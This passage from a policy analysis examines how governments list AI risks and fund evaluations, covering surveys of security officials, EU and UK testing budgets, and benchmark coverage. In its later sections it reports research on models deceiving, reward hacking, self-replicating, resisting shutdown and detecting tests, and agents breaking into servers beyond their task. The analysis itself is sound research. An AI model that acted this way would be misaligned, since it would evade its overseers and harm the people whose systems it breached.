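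Most of the people Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed were current or former government employees, and their support for restricting the government varied with the restriction. When asked to choose red lines, 96 percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Only 56 percent supported banning lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 52 percent supported a red line on mass surveillance, the least popular option. Even a bare majority is more than the cynical explanation predicts, although former officials can voice opinions that serving officials may not.

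Self-protection also fails to explain why official lists so rarely mention power concentration by companies, which threatens governments as much as anyone. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that an office is unlikely to list a danger if doing so would limit its own freedom to act, while another part of the same government may well list it. The EU fits this pattern. Its AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, while the voluntary Code of Practice, written for companies rather than governments, names concentration of power as an example of a risk for them to consider.

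### Military targeting and surveillance

Not all critics of the weapons focus want loss of control added to the list. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal argue that attention to CBRN weapons hides how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

A weapons-centered list of AI risks leaves out a harm that begins with ordinary personal data. AI companies obtain people's photographs, location data and messages through web scraping and data brokers, and train general-purpose models on them. An army or a hostile state can then adapt or query such a model to work out who someone is, where they go and whom they know, and use the answers to draw up a list of targets. If the model is wrong, soldiers may kill the wrong person. This doesn't count as loss of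 control in the official sense, because an officer ordered the target list and the software produced it.

Khlaaf and colleagues think the concern with CBRN has led officials toward two remedies that don't address this problem. One is the computing threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, which exempts a smaller model that an army has tuned for a single task. The other is restricting the release of model weights, which does little to protect personal data because attackers can extract some of a model's training data just by querying it. Khlaaf and colleagues want officials to treat personal data as dangerous, much as they already treat data on pathogens.

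The paper also argues that using commercial models could endanger the army itself. Someone could poison the public data a commercial model learns from, or plant a hidden trigger in it. Military engineers normally trace every component of a system to its source, but nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the internet. The paper therefore recommends keeping personal data out of training, requiring traceability for military AI, and assessing whether armies can build models without commercial ones underneath.

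Their main examples of deadly error are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. None of these, they acknowledge, is a general-purpose model. For general-purpose models, they rely largely on proposals and sales pitches. Microsoft had suggested that pictures from OpenAI's image generator could help train Pentagon systems to see a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. These examples show what companies hoped to sell in 2024, but not that a commercial model's stored personal data had led to a strike.

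The causal claim is also hard to prove. Official lists omit targeting, but they might omit it even if nobody had ever worried about bioweapons, because military AI has its own rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, and the laws of war apply to any strike. A defender of the present lists would say targeting belongs under those rules, not in a civilian testing institute's mandate.

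Those rules also have a gap. Directive 3000.09 exempts unarmed platforms, so software that only recommends targets to a human officer probably falls outside it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the national security memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive and to bring frontier models to soldiers and analysts faster. The case for leaving targeting to military rules depends on what that rewrite contains.

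Security officials may also be underrating the role of personal data. In the same survey, 87 percent agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6 percent ranked that ability among the top three threats, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

### What a thousand documents cover

Researchers at MIT had a language model rate how well each of roughly 1,000 documents covers each category in MIT's catalog of AI risks. The documents came from AGORA, a collection that CSET maintains. The five categories with the most coverage were security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five with the least were AI welfare and rights, risks from many AI systems interacting, economic and cultural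 devaluation, power centralization, and environmental harm.

Weapons are missing from the top five, so the documents as a whole don't center on them. The emphasis on CBRN and cyberattack comes from a smaller group of texts on frontier models and national security. Those texts are unusually influential, however, because they direct what the testing institutes do. A count of documents doesn't measure that influence, since it weights a proposed privacy bill the same as an executive order.

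The collection consists mostly of American federal documents, many of which never became law, so it can't represent the whole world. The MIT researchers also found that the language model often overstated a document's coverage when the document contained general language about governance. That casts more doubt on the high rank of governance failure than on the low rank of power centralization, which was near the bottom even though the model tended to overstate coverage.

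The MIT researchers suggest that coverage may depend on how mature the policy debate on a topic is, whether technical or legal tools exist for it, and how directly it fits established regulatory ideas. These possibilities are close to the explanations based on inherited agencies and ease of measurement. The trade publication TechTarget similarly argued that security threats are easier to identify and assign to an owner, while concentration of power rarely has one clear owner or point of failure.

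### What officials and experts fear

People who work on national security have fears about AI beyond weapons and hacking, so the official lists don't fully match their judgment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the American government, with a median of ten years' service.

When asked for their top three threats from AI to national security, 72 percent of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third at 39 percent each. The American institute's list includes misuse and security flaws in some form, but not disinformation or the gradual ceding of human agency.

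Experts assessing threats to Australia ranked them in a similar order. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats using a method from Britain's national risk assessment. They put access to dangerous capabilities first and gave it a 40 to 50 percent chance of causing at least moderate harm within five years. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93 percent of them rated the government's current measures inadequate.

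The Australian list separates two risks that other lists tend to merge. "Loss of control" means that a laboratory loses control of a model, for example because the model copies itself. "Unauthorised AI behaviour" means that a user gives an agent one goal and the agent pursues others or exceeds its authority. The agent that broke into a server for a market report clearly fits the second category, so nobody has to decide whether stealing one database is serious enough to count as loss of control.

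In 2026, a team led by MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. TechTarget reports that, even assuming better safeguards, the experts gave five of them more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. Power centralization and environmental harm are also among the categories least covered in the documents MIT mapped.

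The probabilities in the three surveys look comparable but answer very different questions.

| Survey | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American officials and experts (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33 percent; middle half of answers from 15 to 75 |
| Australian assessment (The Strategist) | Loss of control causes more than nine deaths or over $20 million in costs | Five years | 10 to 20 percent |
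| MIT-led survey (TechTarget) | A given risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | Above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks on current trends |

The Australian threshold is low enough to include events that Stix and colleagues would call Deviations, which they consider too small to count as loss of control. The American figure is harder to interpret. The institute's press release describes the event as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which sounds like the end of human government. Yet most respondents gave less than a 5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2050. Either they think AI could permanently escape control without killing many people, or they had something milder in mind. The press release also wrongly reports that 33 percent of respondents expected the event, when 33 percent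 was the median probability they gave.

None of these surveys used a random sample. The Institute for Security and Technology invited 350 people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so people already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. Every respondent saw the answer options in the same order, which can favor options near the top. The survey closed before the agent incidents became public, so those incidents did not inflate the answers. The Australian researchers chose the five threats in advance and did not include power concentration. They called for a national AI safety institute based on their findings.

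Even with these weaknesses, the surveys support adding categories to the present lists and give little reason to remove any. Weapons and cyberattack rank at or near the top in all three surveys, and 70 percent of the 25 CBRN specialists in the American survey expected AI to meaningfully raise the risk of bioweapons development within three years.

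## How the categories steer money for evaluations

A government can add a danger to its official list without paying anyone to test for it. A funded test is the highest of the four degrees of recognition, and budgets and contracts show which dangers have reached it. If the categories steer money, tests for a danger should receive funding after officials name it, and tests for the dangers they leave out should receive little.

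### American spending

The American institute gets $10 million a year, which has to cover every danger it studies. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that builds tests of what AI models know about pathogens, reports winning a contract from the American institute for biological threat evaluations, so some of the money has gone to biology.

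Other agencies also test models for weapons risks, and their spending is harder to trace. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, much of the classified testing went to the Energy Department and the NSA, whose budget is classified. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had a budget of about $24 billion in 2024, most of it for warheads. A tenth of one percent of that would be more than twice the American institute's whole budget, though this only illustrates scale and is not an estimate of what the agency spends on testing AI models.

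Nobody outside the government can therefore work out what share of American testing money goes to each danger. But a count based only on the American institute will probably understate spending on weapons and cyberattack more than spending on loss of control, because the memorandum included no classified program for autonomy.

Philanthropic funders tend to favor research on loss of control. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy called for proposals in technical AI safety research and planned to give about $40 million over five months, four times what the American institute gets in a year. Many of the topics concerned a model's own behavior, such as pretending to share its developers' aims during training.

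### British contracts and grants

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI as one of the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind, with roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. UK AISI does not publish the full scope of its research because the work is sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its budget goes to each danger, though some of its contracts and grants are public.

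| Item | Sum | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, partly from companies and charities | Loss of control |
| Planned framework for frontier AI research services | £19.5 million (estimate) | Not divided |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research, a separate body | £8.22 million to start | Cyberattack |
| Delivery of the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | Several |
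| Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 a project | Misuse and loss of control |

The Alignment Project, a global fund launched in 2025, pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to its website, which Britain's AI Security Institute hosts, its first round supported more than 60 projects with an average of about £450,000 each. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told DIGIT that alignment was among the most "urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

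On these figures, Britain has organized over three times as much money for alignment as the government first gave the cyber laboratory, whose launch Sims reported. But the comparison overstates how much public money goes to testing for loss of control. Only part of the Alignment Project's money is public. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft and others added more. The fund also pays for research into fixing the problem, only some of which will produce a test that an official could use.

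The smaller grants cover several dangers at once. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists four priorities: safeguards against misuse, control protocols, alignment and the resilience of society. Control protocols and alignment address loss of control directly. The research services framework, which DSIT estimated at £19.5 million, is a single undivided contract. In July 2025 the institute hired a partner, chosen from 18 bids, to test models' cyber and autonomous capabilities together, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The share of that contract that concerns misuse can't be separated out, because misuse and loss of control draw on the same skills.

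### The European tender, lot by lot

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office sought contractors to help it assess systemic risks, and the Commission divided the money by type of danger before spending it. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000, in six lots.

| Lot | Subject | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.80 million | 20% |
| 2 | Cyber offense | €2.00 million | 22% |
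| 3 | Loss of control | €1.80 million | 20% |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13% |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million | 13% |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

Loss of control gets the same amount as all four kinds of CBRN weapon combined. It may get more in practice, because the software in Lot 6 is for testing agents, and many tests of loss of control need an agent. These sums are planned, and they changed slightly. Licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing of the notice from July 10, estimates the total at €9.33 million.

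The first five lots cover much the same work. According to the tender text, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, each contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to describe how the harm could happen and set thresholds. The contractor then builds new tests that stay private to the Commission, fits existing public tests into the same scheme, and writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk. It also briefs the office regularly on new models and incidents, and runs red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

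The whole tender is worth roughly what the American institute gets in one year, though the AI Office also pays its own small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, just before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models. The chairs of the Code had asked for a safety unit of 100.

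The same specialists turn up more than once. SecureBio builds biological tests for the American institute and, as a member of the group that won the CBRN lot, for the Commission. FAR.AI, the nonprofit research organization that leads that group, is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Technopolis Group, which won work on sociotechnical risks, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code. This is an efficient use of scarce experts, but the Commission and the American institute may both miss biological risks that SecureBio overlooks.

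### What public benchmarks cover

Most published scores for AI models come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that anyone can run. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked in *Bench-2-CoP* how many of those questions relate to the dangers in the EU Code.

The researchers started from the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. After reading what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had published about their tests, they chose five widely used benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which experts had written to be very difficult. They left out tests of pure coding and mathematics. The remaining 194,955 questions were too many to read, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one with the capabilities and propensities it tests. To check the labels, human experts labeled a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities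 and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| CBRN capability | 17 |
| Power-seeking and harmful resistance | 15 |
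| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

The zero counts attracted the most attention, and Prandi and colleagues put them in their abstract. But weapons and cyberattack together account for only 48 questions, or about one in 4,000. General benchmarks therefore neglect nearly all the extreme dangers, and the count is not evidence that testers neglect loss of control in favor of weapons.

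The researchers also used their own judgment to group the labels under the Code's four risks, and reported that 1.7 percent of the questions bear on CBRN, 0.8 percent on cyber offense and 0.4 percent on loss of control. These shares mean very little. Of the 844 questions they assigned to loss of control, 813 carry the label "misalignment", and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Only 17 of the 3,396 questions they assigned to CBRN carry the CBRN label.

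Some of the large numbers are inflated too. More than half the questions, 115,700, come from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. MMLU's test has only about 14,000 questions. The larger figure matches the downloadable file, which includes almost 100,000 practice questions that developers don't normally use for scoring. Removing them would greatly reduce the count for hallucination but wouldn't change the counts that are already zero.

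The bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. The six leave out SecureBio's tests, although OpenAI and Anthropic were already reporting results on them, according to the researchers' own survey. They also leave out WMDP, whose 3,668 questions would multiply the 48 many times over, and RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks on self-replication. A count that included both would seem to show a huge bias toward weapons, but it would also be misleading, because an agent may spend hours on one replication task and seconds on a multiple-choice question.

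### Whether the list or the money came first

The EU is the clearest example of a risk list accompanied by funding. Drafters named loss of control in the first version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in November 2024. The tender notice listed on Licitatia.ro is dated the day the Commission published the final Code, and its first four lots match the Code's four mandatory risks.

The fifth lot, for sociotechnical risks, got as much money as the lot for manipulation, even though discrimination was no longer on the list of risks that companies must assess and manipulation still was. So the AI Office was willing to pay for tests of dangers outside the mandatory list. It might have paid for tests of loss of control even if the drafters had cut that risk from the Code, since the AI Office both oversaw the drafting and wrote the tender, and the same worries could have shaped both. The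 mandatory list is a better predictor of which subjects received a lot than of how much funding each lot received.

The British government funds work on a danger it plays down in public. The February 2025 announcement of the AI Security Institute's new name listed weapons, cyberattack and crime as its concerns. Later that year the institute launched the Alignment Project, with at least £15 million in initial funding for alignment research, which would not be expected if the public categories controlled the money. The institute's research agenda, which scientists wrote and few voters will read, did include autonomous systems, and it is a much better guide to the spending than the announcement.

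The UK government does not always play down the danger of losing control of AI. Its *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* promoted the fund as a way to keep "human control" and protect citizens, and tied it to the prime minister's Plan for Change. Ministers were evidently happy to advertise this work once they had money and famous partners to announce, so in this case the funding made the danger easier to talk about.

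The American case is the weakest evidence on whether the categories steer money, because Congress seems to have underfunded the institute as a whole. Loss of control is missing from the institute's list and has no large public budget in the United States, as the steering explanation predicts. But biosecurity and cybersecurity are on the list, and $10 million is a small budget for them too. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, and a larger budget would allow a better test. If the institute grew to the size of Britain's and still spent nothing on loss of control, the list would be the likely reason.

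Existing tests can also influence which risks appear on official lists, as may have happened when the White House included self-replication in its July 2023 list. SecureBio's history fits this pattern, because leading companies were already using its tests before the Commission hired it. Evaluations of a risk are easier to put out to tender when a supplier already has tests for it.

The benchmark count is evidence that officials did not simply copy their categories from existing tests. If they had, their lists would start with hallucination and bias, for which tens of thousands of questions existed. Britain and the United States instead dropped bias from their institutes' work, and WMDP came after Biden's order. Lists and specialist tests probably reinforce each other. Officials name a danger and fund a contract to test for it, the contractor builds better tests, and those tests make the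 danger harder to remove from the next list. If so, the first few million spent matter more than their size suggests, and a danger left out of the first round of contracts will look less measurable in the second.

### The case against spending more on loss of control

If the Commission moved all of Lot 3's money from loss-of-control testing to CBRN, it could double its weapons tests. The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues provides the best evidence for such a move, although its own conclusion is more balanced.

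The review breaks loss of control into eight properties that a dangerous system would need and rates the studies on each. Three of the researchers independently scored every study on whether its test measures the property it is meant to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They chose between "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority choice became the score. A single "insufficient" made a study "speculative", regardless of its findings. Otherwise, the study counted as weak evidence if most of its scores were "proceed with caution" and as strong evidence if most were "reasonable".

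Six properties were rated "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception, and goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that only resembles the intended one. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. Situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible", and the only study strong enough to support a firm conclusion about any property found evidence against it.

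The studies' recurring weakness was a lack of realism. Across 25 ratings, no study received a "reasonable" score for whether its results would hold outside the experiment. In the shutdown experiments, for example, harmful action was often the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model may have been solving the puzzle it was given. The review also cites Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who compare research on AI scheming to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did.

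Uuk and colleagues conclude from this that regulators who overestimate the risk may divert attention from "more immediate and measurable harms". They give equal weight to the opposite mistake, in which safeguards fall behind what the systems can do, and they recommend steady investment in better tests. A critic who quotes only the first warning leaves out half the argument. That warning is still serious, because bias, fraud and cyberattack have victims now, and a regulator with 36 evaluators cannot study everything.

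The low ratings deserve some trust because the method, if anything, favored higher ones. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, and studies with striking positive results tend to be more influential. The lead author also works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with no obvious reason to want low ratings.

The scoring rules are demanding, however. No responsible tester will let an agent copy itself freely across the internet, so the most dangerous properties may never score well for realism. The verdicts also depend on how strictly the raters interpret the rules. With lenient scoring, agency and strategic deception would rise to "highly plausible", and situational awareness would change from implausible to plausible.

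Newer results have also made some of the studies outdated. The review counts RepliBench as evidence against autonomous replication because the models of early 2025 fell short of what replication requires. By the end of that year, the British institute reported success rates above 50% on its replication tests. The evidence on situational awareness has changed too, because an agent has since worked out that the institute was testing it.

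The agent break-ins of summer 2026 have the realism that the laboratory studies lacked. They also did measurable damage, which weakens the contrast between a speculative control problem and measurable harm. They are weaker evidence about the review's subject, AI that seeks power and resists correction, because an agent can break into a server without wanting to escape human control if its test environment was badly set up and the server was in its way.

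In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) draws a different lesson from the hacks. Taylor, who set up the American institute and now runs an AI company, argues that systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to check them, and calls for public, standardized testing tools. The Commission is instead buying private tests. These are harder for developers to train on than public benchmarks, many of which have this problem according to Prandi and colleagues, but outsiders can't check whether the private tests are any good. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the AI Office was briefing the AI Act's advisory forum on incidents and on the automation of AI research. Its staff were therefore at least following events that no benchmark in the 2025 count would have caught.

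The dispute over money is also narrower than the categories make it look. Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of persuasion and replication are useful against misuse as well, and the British institute's joint contract for cyber and autonomous capabilities works on the same principle. A regulator can pay for those tests without deciding whether misuse or loss of control is worse. The hard choice is whether to fund tests of propensity, which reveal much less about how much a model would help a terrorist.
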